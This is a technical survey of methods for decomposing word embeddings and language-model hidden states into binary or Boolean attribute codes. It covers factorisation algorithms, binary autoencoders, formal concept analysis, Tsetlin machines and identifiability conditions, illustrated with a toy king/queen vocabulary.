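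In a real vocabulary, most corners are empty. Twenty attributes give more than a million corners, so 100,000 words can fill at most a tenth of them. Two corners can also fall on the same point. If the plural direction were (1,3), *men* would be at (2,4), the same point as *queen*, and you couldn't tell from the vector alone which code was right. With noisy vectors, the same ambiguity arises when two corners are merely close together.

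Korchinski and colleagues write their attributes as +1 and −1, which describes the same points from a different origin. In the toy example, that origin is the centre of the words, (1.5, 2.5), and each attribute adds or subtracts half of its direction vector. They also add a neutral value for words like *table*, so a binary code for *table*, *man* and *woman* needs two bits, such as "has a gender" and "female".

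### Why the search is hard

If we know the codes, least squares gives us the directions, as in the experiments with roots and suffixes. If we know the directions, we have to find the nearest corner for each word, and 20 attributes give about a million corners to choose from. If we know neither, the codes for 100,000 words contain two million bits, which can be set in $2^{2{,}000{,}000}$ ways.

Shortcuts such as rounding ordinary coefficients to 0 or 1 can fail when directions overlap. For example, with directions (1,0) and (0.9,0.3) and no base, a word at (1.14,0.18) has a coefficient of 0.6 for each direction. Both coefficients round to 1, but the two directions add up to (1.9,0.3), which is 0.77 away from the word, while the first direction alone is only 0.23 away.

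Changing one bit at a time can fail too. For a word at exactly (0.9,0.3), the right code is the second direction alone. If the search starts from the first direction alone, switching the second on or the first off increases the error. Only changing both bits at once reduces it. An algorithm that alternates between updating codes and directions can therefore get stuck on a wrong set of codes.

### Separating the continuous part from the binary part

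Alleman and Fusi study this problem because a distributed code can look as if it was made by combining abstract categories. Undoing the combination, which they call "demixing", means factorising $X$ into $W$ and $S$ as before, with $W$ continuous and $S$ binary.

They present two algorithms, one for low-rank data and one for full-rank data. The rank of a set of vectors is the number of independent dimensions they fill. Once we subtract the base, ten attributes fill at most ten dimensions of a 300-dimensional embedding, which narrows the search considerably. Noise and additional attributes spread the vectors into more dimensions, until the data have full rank.

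Alleman and Fusi tested the algorithms' reliability on extensive simulated data, then used them to interpret word embeddings, where they expected some compositional structure. Simulations are the stricter test because the researcher has chosen the codes and can count the wrong bits. Word embeddings have no known correct codes, so someone has to judge whether the words that share a bit have anything in common. The verdict is therefore only that recovery "sort of" works, and Alleman and Fusi present their algorithms as a promising direction rather than a solution.

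### Testing every pattern on a few words

In 2013, Slawski, Hein and Lutsik described an algorithm in *Matrix factorization with Binary Components* that finds an exact binary factorisation of low-rank, noise-free data whenever one exists. They wanted to separate the cell types in blood samples, where the zeros and ones record whether a chemical mark is present at each site on the DNA, but the same mathematics applies to words.

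In the toy vocabulary, we can measure each word from *man* and list each coordinate's values for *man*, *king*, *woman* and *queen*. The first coordinate gives (0, 2, −1, 1) and the second gives (0, 1, 2, 3). If the model holds, each of these lists is a weighted sum of the attributes' on-off lists. If the attribute directions are also independent, each on-off list is a weighted sum of the coordinate lists. So the task is to find weights that combine the two coordinate lists into lists of zeros and ones.

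There are infinitely many weights to try, but choosing the values for *king* and *woman* fixes both weights, and therefore the value for *queen*. That leaves only four cases:

| King | Woman | Resulting value for queen | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Discard, since no word has the attribute |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Royal |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Female |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Reject, since 2 is not allowed |

The algorithm has found both attributes without labels. Solving a system of linear equations then gives the directions.

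With $r$ attributes, this procedure picks $r$ suitable words, tries all $2^r$ patterns on them and checks each pattern against the rest of the vocabulary. Slawski and colleagues also require the weights in each coordinate to sum to 1, which reduces the number of patterns to $2^{r-1}$, but they say that the method doesn't depend on this. For $n$ words with $d$ coordinates each, the number of operations grows as

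$$nr2^r+ndr+r^2d$$

Extra words or coordinates add little computation, but each extra attribute slightly more than doubles the first term. For 10,000 words, that term is about 100 million with 10 attributes, 210 billion with 20 and 320 trillion with 30.

Slawski and colleagues reduce the work by checking patterns against one word at a time and discarding those that fail. The Littlewood–Offord lemma from combinatorics limits how many patterns can survive each check. With 25 attributes, checking a single word cuts about 16.8 million patterns to at most 5.4 million, provided that none of the weights involved is zero. In practice, the reduction is usually larger. They also used CPLEX, a commercial program for optimisation with whole numbers, which made the search feasible with as many as 80 attributes. In their experiments, the CPLEX search always found the correct lists and no others.

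When the data are noisy, no pattern gives exact zeros and ones. If *queen* were at (2,4.2), the royal pattern would give it 1.04, the female pattern 1.08 and the rejected pattern 2.12. The approximate version of the algorithm reduces the data to its strongest $r-1$ dimensions, rounds every value to 0 or 1, and keeps the $r$ patterns that rounding changes least. The researcher has to specify $r$ in advance.

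Requiring independent directions also rules out overcomplete dictionaries. A 300-dimensional embedding can have at most about 300 independent directions, whereas the sparse dictionaries for such embeddings had 1,000 to 3,000.

### A step function for hidden states

Another way to avoid the search is to train an encoder that computes the bits directly, as sparse autoencoders do for strengths. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, replaced the usual cut-off with a step function:

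$$s=\mathrm{step}(Vx),\qquad \hat x=Ws+d$$

Each hidden unit computes a weighted sum and outputs 1 if the sum is zero or more and 0 if it is negative. By default, there are four times as many hidden units as coordinates in the hidden state.

Because this encoder has no added constants, every threshold is at zero. In the toy vocabulary, it could identify the female words but not the royal ones, since no line through the origin separates *king* and *queen* from *man* and *woman*. Measuring the words from their centre would solve the problem. In a space with many dimensions, a component that all the vectors share can serve as the constant.

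A step function is flat everywhere except at the jump, so gradient descent can't use its slope to adjust the weights. During training, Cho and colleagues instead use the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve. This slope is 0.25 at the threshold and about 0.02 at a distance of 4, so the units closest to switching receive the largest adjustments.

The training objective adds two penalties to the reconstruction error. The first is on the entropy of the units, which measures how much information they carry across a batch of inputs. A unit has low entropy if it is on for almost none of the inputs or almost all of them. The second penalty is on covariance and discourages units from switching on together. Cho and colleagues object that the sparsity penalty in ordinary sparse autoencoders applies to each input separately, so it doesn't stop a unit from being active on a large share of unrelated inputs.

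To test the entropy measure, Cho and colleagues generated data by summing random subsets of $r$ perpendicular directions, flipping a fair coin to decide whether to include each one. Such data contain $r$ bits of information. The autoencoder's estimates were close to $r$ for different numbers of hidden units, but clearly too high when it was trained without the two penalties. This is encouraging, but the data fit the model perfectly, and the test measures how much information the codes contain, not whether each unit matches one of the original directions. The paper's formula also counts a fair coin flip as half a bit, so one unit per direction would give $r/2$ instead of $r$. Cho and colleagues don't explain the difference.

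They then trained separate autoencoders on hidden states from each layer of Llama 3.2-1B, taken at different positions in 262,144 texts. Entropy rose with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off, at higher values in deeper layers. In a sentiment task, giving the model more worked examples lowered the entropy, which Cho and colleagues interpret as the removal of information irrelevant to the task. These results concern how much information the codes contain and don't depend on whether the units can be named.

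Cho and colleagues report that the method avoided the frequently active features common in sparse autoencoders and produced more interpretable features than any method they compared it with.

### Sixteen bits for a news story

Iacus and Qi (2026) use far fewer bits in Interpretable Sparse Binary Coding (ISBC) because they want groups of documents that a person can inspect. ISBC takes document embeddings from an existing model and learns 16 bits for each document, about six of which are active. Their main example is AG News, which has 127,600 short news items in four categories, with 1,024-dimensional embeddings from a Qwen model.

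The encoder is a small neural network with a hidden layer, so it can compute bits that no single weighted sum and threshold could. The decoder only adds directions to a constant. ISBC therefore assumes that attributes combine additively, but not that each can be read out linearly.

Besides reducing the reconstruction error, training pushes each document towards six active bits and each bit towards being active in 6/16, or 37.5%, of the documents. It also discourages correlated bits and uncertain decisions. The penalty on each bit's activation rate is essential. When Iacus and Qi removed it, all three training runs produced codes in which the same six bits were on for every document. Such codes meet the target of six active bits but don't distinguish between documents.

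With all the penalties in place, documents had 5.94 active bits on average, and 87% had between five and seven. The codes formed 12,174 distinct profiles, or complete patterns of 16 bits. Of these, 422 covered half the collection, and 4,445 each belonged to a single document.

Two profiles that differ in one bit are neighbours on the cube, and comparing them shows what that bit distinguishes when the others stay the same. Iacus and Qi compared two large groups of stories, almost all about sports, that differed only in bit 8. *Touchdown* or *quarterback* appeared in 46% of the stories with the bit on and 2% of those with it off. *Home run* or *inning* appeared in 1% and 24%, respectively.

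The name "American football" can't apply to bit 8 across the whole collection, though it would be a natural choice. Every bit is on for at least 33.7% of the documents, or about 43,000, and only 31,900 are sports stories. Bit 8 must therefore also be on for at least 11,000 stories about other subjects, and the decoder adds the same direction to all of them. Requiring every bit to be equally common makes it hard for any bit to represent a rare attribute.

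To compare ISBC with other methods, Iacus and Qi kept each method's codes fixed and refitted the directions by least squares. The score, R², is the share of the embeddings' variation that the reconstruction captures:

| 16-bit code | Average number of active bits | R² after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| ISBC | 5.9 | 0.161 |
| HypotheSAEs, on-off version | 6.0 | 0.141 |
| BinarySentEmb | 8.0 | 0.000 |
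| ITQ, six largest values only | 6.0 | 0.152 |
| ITQ | 8.0 | 0.172 |

HypotheSAEs is a sparse autoencoder, used here only to record which six units were active. BinarySentEmb, a method for compressing sentence embeddings, gave every document the same code and so captured nothing. The original study used codes of 512 to 4,096 bits, so failure at 16 bits is weak evidence against the method. Iterative quantisation (ITQ) rotates the data's 16 strongest dimensions and records only the sign of each coordinate.

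ISBC reconstructs the embeddings best among the codes with about six active bits, but only by a small margin. ITQ, which has a linear encoder, comes within 0.01 of ISBC when limited to six bits and does better than ISBC when it uses eight. ISBC's nonlinear encoder makes little difference to reconstruction on these data.

Principal component analysis, which finds the best 16 directions when coefficients can take any value, reaches 0.245. Refitting the directions raised ISBC's score only from 0.160 to 0.161, so the shortfall comes from the codes rather than the directions. With 32 bits, half of them active, ISBC reaches 0.234 and principal component analysis reaches 0.359, so the binary code still captures about two-thirds as much.

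The codes can be useful for identifying broad topics despite their low reconstruction scores. A classifier using the 16 bits identified the category of a news story with 85.6% accuracy, averaged over the four categories, compared with 91.1% for the full embeddings. In a collection of tweets about airlines, accuracy using the bits was 97.6% for the airline but only 54.4% for the sentiment.

Iacus and Qi also report that different random initial values in training change both the complete profiles and which documents activate individual bits, and they warn against treating the profiles as a unique classification. The number 12,174 is therefore specific to one trained encoder rather than a property of the news. Applying the same method to embeddings from five different models gave between 4,862 and 20,470 profiles, with limited agreement on which documents belonged together. Individual bits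 matched better across the models than whole profiles did.

### Bits that need no meaning

Much of the work on binary embeddings aims instead to save memory and speed up searches. A vector of 300 32-bit numbers takes up 9,600 bits, so a 256-bit code is 37.5 times smaller. A computer can also compare two codes quickly by counting the positions where they agree.

*Near-lossless Binarization of Word Embeddings* (2018) uses an autoencoder to convert word vectors into binary codes. The encoder multiplies a word vector by a matrix and applies a step function, and the decoder reconstructs a real-valued vector from the bits. The design resembles the Binary Autoencoder, but its purpose is compression. The code can be any length, regardless of the original vector's size.

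Bits can preserve similarity without representing attributes such as female or royal. One classic method draws random planes through the origin and records which side of each plane a vector is on. The chance that a plane separates two vectors is proportional to the angle between them. In the toy vocabulary, *king* and *queen* are about 30 degrees apart and would differ in about one-sixth of the bits, while *man* and *woman* are 45 degrees apart and would differ in a quarter.

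Making a code compact can conflict with making its bits correspond to attributes. A bit carries the most information when it is on for half the words, so a compact code needs bits that are close to that rate. But most attributes a person would name, such as being royal or being a fruit, apply to very few words. A good score for compression or search is therefore little evidence that the bits correspond to attributes.

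### When degrees become bits

Linguists have disagreed about whether meanings consist of on-off features since long before word embeddings. *Sparser is better* (Guillot, Prouteau and Dugué, 2023) recounts how the "componential analysis" of the 1950s and 1960s described words with binary features. In the 1970s, prototype theory introduced weighted features, which allow a robin to be a more typical bird than a penguin.

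To measure what binary codes lose, Guillot and colleagues compared word similarities with human ratings. They kept only the largest coefficients in each vector and then replaced every non-zero coefficient with 1. They did this for word2vec and two kinds of sparse embedding: SPINE, a sparse autoencoder, and SINr, which builds its coordinates from groups of words that often occur together.

Scores fell for all three. SPINE and SINr lost relatively little when the training corpus had 100 million tokens and more when it had 11 million, while word2vec's scores collapsed. This is expected because almost every word2vec coordinate is non-zero, so replacing them all with 1 makes the words nearly identical. Keeping only the coordinates largest in magnitude helps, but the replacement still erases their signs, so strongly positive and strongly negative values become identical.

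The on-off codes improved as Guillot and colleagues removed more of the small coefficients, until 50 to 100 remained per word. They attribute this to binary codes giving weak coefficients the same weight as strong ones. Psychological experiments suggest that people can handle about ten features at a time, but keeping only that many per word lowered performance even when the coefficients retained their strengths.

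The news experiment measures the loss more directly. HypotheSAEs captured 21.6% of the variation in the embeddings when it used the strengths of the active units. Without the strengths, the same active units captured 14.1%, about a third less, even with refitted directions.

Mixtures are also hard to represent with a binary code. The average of *king* and *woman* is equally far from all four toy words, so no code fits best. In the earlier example where *king* and *woman* shared a spelling, the nearest corner is *king*, so a binary code loses the rarer sense completely.

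Using several bits for one attribute can restore degrees. Cho and colleagues do this with "more-bit decoding", which combines several bits into one real-valued strength, though the features then separate somewhat less cleanly. The extra bits may also not mean anything on their own. Suppose *tiny*, *small*, *large* and *huge* have the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a size direction. One bit can only separate the first two words from the last two. Two bits worth 1 and 2 reproduce all four values exactly, but the first bit is then on for *small* and *huge* and off for *tiny* and *large*. Three bits worth 1 each could mean "at least small", "at least large" and "huge". But these bits tend to switch on together, so the Binary Autoencoder and ISBC would penalize their covariance, while the two-bit code incurs no such penalty.

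## Boolean decomposition with logical operations

Boolean decomposition combines parts with logical OR, so 1 and 1 give 1, whereas binary decomposition adds them to give 2. In Boolean decomposition, the patterns, the codes and the table they reproduce all contain only zeros and ones.

### When one and one make one

Miettinen, Mielikäinen and colleagues, in *The Discrete Basis Problem*, explain the idea with university courses. Students of systems take operating systems and programming languages, while students of software take programming languages and compilers. A student who combines the two takes programming languages once, not twice. If the columns are operating systems, programming languages and compilers, and the student who combines them is in the middle row, then

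$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\1&1&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\circ\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

where $\circ$ is matrix multiplication with OR in place of addition. The two patterns are 110 and 011, and the middle row is their union. Ordinary addition would give 121 there. Since none of the three rows is a weighted sum of the other two, an ordinary factorisation needs three parts to reproduce the table. The best it can do with two turns the middle row into (0.85, 1.21, 0.85).

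The saving grows with the table. If a 70-by-70 table has zeros on the diagonal and ones everywhere else, an exact factorisation takes 70 parts with addition and only eight with OR. But OR can also need more parts than addition, as it does when we list the toy words by four attributes:

| Word | Male | Female | Royal | Common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| king | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
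| woman | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| queen | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Here *king* minus *man* plus *woman* equals *queen* exactly, so three parts are enough for an ordinary factorisation. A Boolean factorisation needs four, because OR can't subtract and each part can cover at most two of the eight ones.

### The Discrete Basis Problem

Real tables rarely have a short exact factorisation, so Miettinen and colleagues ask for the best approximate one. In their Discrete Basis Problem, we have a zero-one table $C$ with one row per document or word, and a number of patterns $k$. The task is to find zero-one codes $S$ and patterns $B$ that leave as few wrong cells as possible:

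$$\min_{S,B}\ \sum_{i,j}\big|c_{ij}-(S\circ B)_{ij}\big|$$

The problem is NP-hard, and so is approximating the smallest error within any constant factor. An algorithm that always came within ten times the smallest error would have to reach zero error whenever an exact solution exists, and deciding whether one exists is NP-hard. If the patterns are known, finding the codes means trying $2^k$ combinations for each row, which is practical only for small $k$.

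Miettinen and colleagues therefore use a heuristic. For each pair of columns, it computes what share of the rows with a 1 in the first column also have a 1 in the second. For each first column, it then forms a candidate pattern from all the second columns whose share reaches a threshold $\tau$. It picks candidates one at a time, each time choosing the one that scores highest on the number of 1s not yet covered that it would cover, minus a penalty for covering 0s.

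The threshold matters even in the courses table. Everyone who takes operating systems takes programming languages, but only two-thirds of those who take programming languages take operating systems. With $\tau=0.7$, the candidates are 110, 010 and 011, and the algorithm finds the exact answer. With $\tau=0.6$, the candidate from programming languages is 111 instead of 010. If the reward for covering a one equals the penalty for covering a zero, 111 has the best score, so the algorithm picks it first and uses it for every row. This makes two cells wrong, and no later pattern can correct them.

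On a table recording which words occur in 12,841 research abstracts, the heuristic found patterns such as *cell*, *gene*, *molecular*, *protein*. With 20 patterns, it got about 545,000 entries wrong, slightly fewer than the 555,000 from singular value decomposition (SVD, the standard least-squares factorisation) rounded to zeros and ones. But the table has only 564,462 ones, so predicting that no abstract contains any word would produce only slightly more errors. On students' course records, SVD was clearly better, with about 22,000 errors against the heuristic's 32,000. Miettinen and colleagues suggest that their greedy search may be partly responsible.

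### Getting zeros and ones from real numbers

Word embeddings contain real numbers, so Boolean factorisation can't take them as they are. The simplest remedy is to replace every coordinate above some cut-off with 1 and the rest with 0. In the toy vocabulary, the result depends on the cut-off:

| Word | Vector | Cut-off 1.5 | Cut-off 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | (1,1) | 00 | 00 |
| king | (3,2) | 11 | 10 |
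| woman | (0,3) | 01 | 01 |
| queen | (2,4) | 11 | 01 |

The lower cut-off gives *queen* the same code as *king*, and the higher one gives it the same code as *woman*. Rotating the embedding would change the codes again, although the rotated vectors are just as good. Applying a cut-off of 5 to the dot products with the probes (2,1) and (−1,2) recovers royalty and gender exactly, but only because we already knew which probes to use.

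The alternative is to use the co-occurrence table from which the embedding comes. Its columns are context words, so a 1 means that the row's word occurs near the column's word more often than some cut-off.

### Formal concept analysis

Formal concept analysis is a branch of mathematics that finds every group of words with something in common in such a table. For a set of words $A$, let $A^{\uparrow}$ be the contexts that all of them share. For a set of contexts $B$, let $B^{\downarrow}$ be the words that have all of them. The pair $(A,B)$ is a formal concept if

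$$A^{\uparrow}=B\quad\text{and}\quad B^{\downarrow}=A$$

In a formal concept, we can't add a word without losing a shared context, or add a context without losing a word. If we reorder the table's rows and columns to bring a concept's cells together, they form a block of ones that we can't enlarge without including a zero. The courses table has four concepts, including the two patterns from its factorisation. We can replace the parts of any exact Boolean factorisation with formal concepts, because enlarging each block as far as possible only covers cells that are already 1.

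Maeda, Torii and Hidaka (2024), in *Decomposing Co-occurrence Matrices into Interpretable Components as Formal Concepts*, illustrate this with 24 invented sentences in which kings and queens live in a palace and men and women in a house. When plotted, *king*, *queen*, *man*, *woman* and their plurals form the corners of a box, much like the cube of on-off codes. The table has 28 formal concepts. Eight are single words, 12 are pairs that differ in one attribute (the edges of the box), six are groups of four (its faces), and two are the trivial concepts at the top and bottom. One face is *king*, *queen*, *kings* and *queens*, which share the context *palace* and can be labelled "royal".

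The concepts form a lattice, an ordering in which any two concepts have a largest concept inside both (their meet) and a smallest concept containing both (their join). The meet acts as AND; for example, *king* is the meet of royal, masculine and singular. The join often contains more than a plain OR would. *King* and *woman* share only the singular context, so their join also contains *man* and *queen*.

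Listing every formal concept can be impractical. The 70-by-70 table above needs only eight patterns, but it has $2^{70}$ formal concepts, because each subset of its rows defines a different one.

### Concepts in Wikipedia counts

Real co-occurrence tables also need a cut-off, and the choice of cut-off determines which concepts result. In the four-word model of co-occurrence, *man* has a ratio of 1.2 with *woman*, 0.6 with *king* and 0.4 with *queen*. A cut-off of 1 yields the concepts {*man*, *woman*} and {*king*, *queen*}, which capture royalty but not gender. Lowering it to 0.5 adds the gender concepts {*man*, *king*} and {*woman*, *queen*}. It also adds {*man*, *queen*}, because these two words share the contexts *woman* and *king*, even though they have no attribute in common.

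Maeda and colleagues let the cut-off vary from concept to concept. They built a table of positive PMI values for the 10,000 most frequent words in Wikipedia. Their algorithm starts from a few seed words and does the following:

1. For each context word, take the lowest value that any seed has with it.
2. Keep the $k$ contexts for which this lowest value is highest, and use the last of these values as the cut-off.
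3. Return every word whose values with all $k$ contexts reach the cut-off.

With $k=3$ and a cut-off of 3.95, the seeds *large* and *huge* also bring in *enormous* and *vast* through the contexts *sums*, *amounts* and *quantities*. With a cut-off of 2.45, the seeds *quicker*, *bigger* and *warmer* produce a group of comparatives, which a single cut-off of 3.95 for the whole table would have broken up. Different seeds can also separate the senses of a word. For example, *tie* belongs to one concept with *shirt* and *jacket*, another with *teams* and *playoffs*, and a third with *rope* and *cable*.

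To test whether the concepts match human categories, Maeda and colleagues tried each pair of words in a category as seeds and kept the pair that recovered the most members. For comparison, they took the words with the highest cosine similarity to the average of the same two seeds. Precision is the share of returned words that belong to the category, including words missing from the official list that one of the researchers judged correct. Recall is the share of listed words that the method found.

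| Test set | Precision, concepts | Precision, cosine | Recall, concepts | Recall, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battig (53 categories) | 81.7% | 67.8% | 64.4% | 50.5% |
| BLESS (17 categories) | 84.3% | 74.5% | 67.0% | 57.5% |
| Series | 82.7% | 75.6% | 76.8% | 67.5% |
| Syntactic | 61.5% | 61.8% | 56.3% | 54.6% |

Formal concepts did better than the cosine method on the three sets of semantic categories and about equally well on the grammatical ones. However, the comparison used the seeds that worked best for formal concepts, and the cosine method might have done better with its own best seeds. The figures also measure how well the closest concept matches a known category, which is easier than finding a category without knowing it in advance.

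A second version avoids cut-offs by letting words belong to a concept to varying degrees. Under the definition Maeda and colleagues chose, finding such concepts amounts to non-negative matrix factorisation, so the parts again combine by addition. They labelled 900 of these parts by hand and judged all but 39 to be at least meaningful groups, though they gave only 330 a fully descriptive label.

### Words defined by other words

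Tsetlin machines learn logical rules directly from text. *Tsetlin Machine Embedding* (Bhattarai, Granmo and colleagues, 2024) uses one to represent words by a shared pool of 600 clauses, each joining a few context words with AND. *Surgery* and *heart* share the clauses "went AND hospital" and "old AND disease AND patient". *Heart* is also linked to "woman AND love", and *surgery* to "injury AND game AND racing".

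Each clause keeps a score for every vocabulary word and includes the words whose scores are above a threshold. To train it, the software picks a target word and merges 25 random documents that all contain the word, or 25 that all lack it, into one set of words. It then updates the clauses that count in favour of the target:

- If the target belongs and the clause matches, the scores of words in the set rise, those of absent words sometimes fall, and the clause's weight for the target goes up.
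- If the target belongs but the clause doesn't match, all scores sometimes fall, which can remove words from the clause.
- If the clause matches but the target doesn't belong, the scores of absent words outside the clause rise, which can add a word that would have prevented the match, and the weight goes down.

Because the documents are merged, the words in a clause may never have occurred in the same document. For example, "injury AND game AND racing" requires only that each word occur somewhere among the 25 merged documents.

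The clauses are logical, but the machine combines them arithmetically. To predict a word, it adds the weights of the matching clauses and checks whether the total is at least zero. For similarity tests, Bhattarai and colleagues also used the weights rather than the on-off codes. The average correlation with human ratings was 0.52, compared with 0.58 for word2vec and 0.57 for GloVe.

Bhattarai and colleagues used the on-off codes for six text-classification tasks. The codes were slightly more accurate than GloVe on three tasks and slightly less accurate on the other three, although about 20% of the words had only random vectors. Their claim of better results than GloVe on all six tasks refers to a hybrid that used GloVe vectors for those words.

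The original method also trained the whole vocabulary together, so adding a word meant starting again. *Scalable Multi-phase Word Embedding Using Conjunctive Propositional Clauses* (Kadhim, Jiao and Shafik, 2025) first learned about each word separately, then combined the results in another training phase. *Omni TM-AE* (Kadhim, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) removed the extra phase by using the scores of the words that the clauses leave out. In one clause for *happy*, only *fox* was above the threshold, while *sad*, *angry* and *rich* were below it. The new vectors average these scores over the clauses and have one coordinate per vocabulary word. By keeping the scores, which a purely logical clause discards, they reached an average correlation of 0.546 with human ratings on five tests, almost the same as 100-dimensional word2vec vectors (0.545).

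Kadhim, Jiao and colleagues (2026) report in *FastOmniTMAE* that earlier versions took days or even months to train. Their redesign lets each clause update without waiting for the total vote. This made training up to five times faster in a classification test, and the embeddings were of similar quality.

### Words that switch bits on and off

*Discrete Word Embedding for Logical Natural Language Understanding* (2020) keeps a form of vector arithmetic by treating each word as an action that changes a list of yes-no propositions. A word $x$ has a set of propositions to switch off, $\mathrm{DEL}(x)$, and a set to switch on, $\mathrm{ADD}(x)$. Adding the word to a state $s$ gives

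$$s\mathbin{\hat+}x=(s\setminus\mathrm{DEL}(x))\cup\mathrm{ADD}(x)$$

and subtracting it swaps the roles of the two sets. The paper illustrates this with two propositions:

| Word | Switches off | Switches on |
|---|---|---|
| man | female | nothing |
| king | female | status |
| woman | nothing | female |
| queen | nothing | female, status |

Starting from any state, adding *king* switches status on and female off. Subtracting *man* switches female on, and adding *woman* leaves it on, so the result is the same as adding *queen*. However, *king* minus *man* already gives *queen*, because undoing *man* switches female on even if it was off to begin with. Order also matters, since *king* followed by *woman* has the effect of *queen*, while *woman* followed by *king* has the effect of *king*. Switching a feature off twice is the same as switching it off once, so *king* plus *man* has the same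 effect as *king*.

The model learns these sets with a modified version of word2vec that predicts a word from its neighbours. Each neighbour in turn updates a list of bits, switching each bit on, switching it off or leaving it unchanged. Training makes the final list resemble the one that the missing word would produce. The table compares this model with ordinary word2vec for different numbers of bits.

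| Test | word2vec, 200 | Propositional, 200 | word2vec, 1,000 | Propositional, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word similarity (correlation) | 0.528 | 0.509 | 0.488 | 0.545 |
| Analogies (accuracy) | 0.438 | 0.273 | 0.333 | 0.373 |
| Text classification (accuracy) | 0.890 | 0.867 | 0.920 | 0.930 |

With enough coordinates, the discrete codes did slightly better than word2vec on similarity and classification. Their best analogy score was lower than word2vec's best, even though the researchers tried several orders of operations and reported the one that scored highest.

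Because the codes are logical, standard planning software can search for a sequence of words with the same effect as a given word. The software proved that none of the test words had an exact paraphrase. With approximate matches allowed, it returned "valley lake nearby delta" for *river* and "diet apple drink" for *pepsi*, but also "wish talk" for *yell*.

### Inclusion and degree

Logical codes can express that every dog is an animal but not every animal a dog. A dot product can't, because it is the same in both directions. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* tries to get such inclusions from the real-valued vectors of language models. It gives each attribute a direction $d_m$ and a threshold $\tau_m$, so that a concept with attributes $Y$ is the region where all the conditions hold:

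$$\{v:\ v\cdot d_m\ge\tau_m\ \text{for every } m\in Y\}$$

The paper proves that these regions yield a concept lattice, but so does any table of zeros and ones, including one built from random directions. The evidence therefore depends on whether the attributes and inclusions are correct. On WordNet terms for animals, plants and food, the F1 score for attributes (which combines precision and recall) was between 78 and 83%, compared with 45 to 48% for random directions. For events and mental concepts it was 70 to 75%. GPT-4o supplied the reference answers, so these scores measure agreement with another language model. Predictions of which concepts include others, checked against WordNet, scored between 57 and 77%.

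The results for meets and joins are less convincing. The join of *dog* and *wolf* gives *predator* and *canine*, as it should, but their meet gives *terrier* and *beagle*, which aren't wolves. The scoring formula also doesn't match the paper's definition of a meet as having the attributes of both concepts. It takes the lower of the two values for each attribute, which keeps only the attributes the concepts share. In formal concept analysis, shared attributes define the join.

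Strict AND also magnifies errors, because a single wrong attribute makes it fail. If a concept has ten attributes and we read each one correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, all ten are right only 35% of the time. The paper therefore scores inclusion by degree, using a weighted sum that gives more weight to the stronger attributes and can tolerate one wrong attribute.

The purely logical codes also lose information about the distances between words. In the four-word model, *king* is closer to *queen* than to *man*, but its on-off attributes differ from those of each word by one bit. Unlike a Boolean decomposition, a binary decomposition can preserve the difference in distance by making the royal direction longer than the female one.

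## When a decomposition is the only one that fits

If several decompositions reproduce the word vectors equally well, we can't conclude from a good fit that *queen* consists of royal and female rather than some other pair of parts. A decomposition is identifiable when it is the only one that fits, apart from harmless changes such as reordering the attributes.

### Mixing the directions

Without a constraint on the codes, no decomposition is identifiable. For any invertible matrix $A$,

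$$WS=(WA)(A^{-1}S)$$

The directions in $WA$ are mixtures of the old ones, and the codes in $A^{-1}S$ undo the mixing. In the toy vocabulary, with vectors measured from *man*, we can replace royal (2,1) and female (−1,2) with their sum, (1,3), and their difference, (3,−1). The code for *king* is then (½, ½), the code for *woman* is (½, −½) and the code for *queen* is (1, 0). These codes still produce the correct vectors, but neither new direction stands for royalty or sex.

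Here the codes change while the vectors stay fixed, unlike in a rotation of the whole embedding, which turns the vectors and directions together and leaves the codes unchanged.

Singular value decomposition removes the ambiguity by requiring perpendicular directions and uncorrelated coefficients, and its answer is unique if no two directions are equally strong. But Kueng and Tropp (2019), in *Binary Component Decomposition Part II*, warn that the directions usually can't be interpreted and that perpendicularity may not suit the application. A constraint that makes the answer unique helps find attributes only if the attributes satisfy it.

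### Three ways to code four words

Requiring on-off codes rules out most choices of $A$. Suppose each toy word gets two bits, and each bit that is on adds a direction to a shared base vector. The four word vectors are different, so the words need different codes, and there are 24 ways to assign 00, 01, 10 and 11. Many of these are equivalent. Swapping the two bits in every code only renames the attributes, and flipping the gender bit in every code replaces "female" with "male" and moves the base from *man* to *woman*. Codings that are not equivalent differ in which word has the opposite code to *man*, so there are three.

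In a binary decomposition, words with opposite codes must have the same sum as the other two words, because each pair contains the base twice and each direction once. Only one coding passes this test:

| Opposite of *man* | *Man* plus its opposite | Sum of the other two | Fits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| queen | (3,5) | king + woman = (3,5) | Yes |
| king | (4,3) | woman + queen = (2,7) | No |
| woman | (1,4) | king + queen = (5,6) | No |

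The test tolerates some noise. In both failures the sums are 4.47 apart, so the right coding would still fit best if we moved *queen* by up to half that distance, 2.24.

Without *queen*, all three codings fit perfectly. They differ only in whether they place the fourth word at (2,4), (−2,2) or (4,0). Words that have only one attribute each therefore can't determine which coding is right, so the data must contain words that combine the attributes.

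The number of bits also needs a limit. If each word has its own bit, and that bit's direction is the word's vector, the decomposition fits any set of vectors perfectly. This is the local representation that Hinton and colleagues described, and it doesn't capture what words have in common.

### A condition for unique bits

Kueng and Tropp proved a general condition for uniqueness. Their model has no base, so we again measure from *man*. The directions must be linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The second requirement concerns lists of zeros and ones with one entry per word:

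- one list for each attribute, marking the words that have it
- one list for each pair of attributes, marking the words that have both
- one list that marks every word

These lists are Schur independent if none of them is a weighted sum of the others. In that case, the decomposition with the fewest bits is unique up to the order of the attributes. With the words in the order *man*, *king*, *woman*, *queen*, the toy lists are 0101 for royal, 0011 for female, 0001 for both and 1111 for every word, and they are Schur independent. Without *queen*, the condition fails because the list for both is 000, which is a weighted sum of the others with every weight set to zero.

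With $r$ attributes there are $1+r+r(r-1)/2$ lists, and they can't be independent if they outnumber the words. Twenty attributes therefore need at least 211 words, and 10,000 words allow at most 140 attributes. Kueng and Tropp say that, roughly speaking, almost all collections within this limit satisfy the condition.

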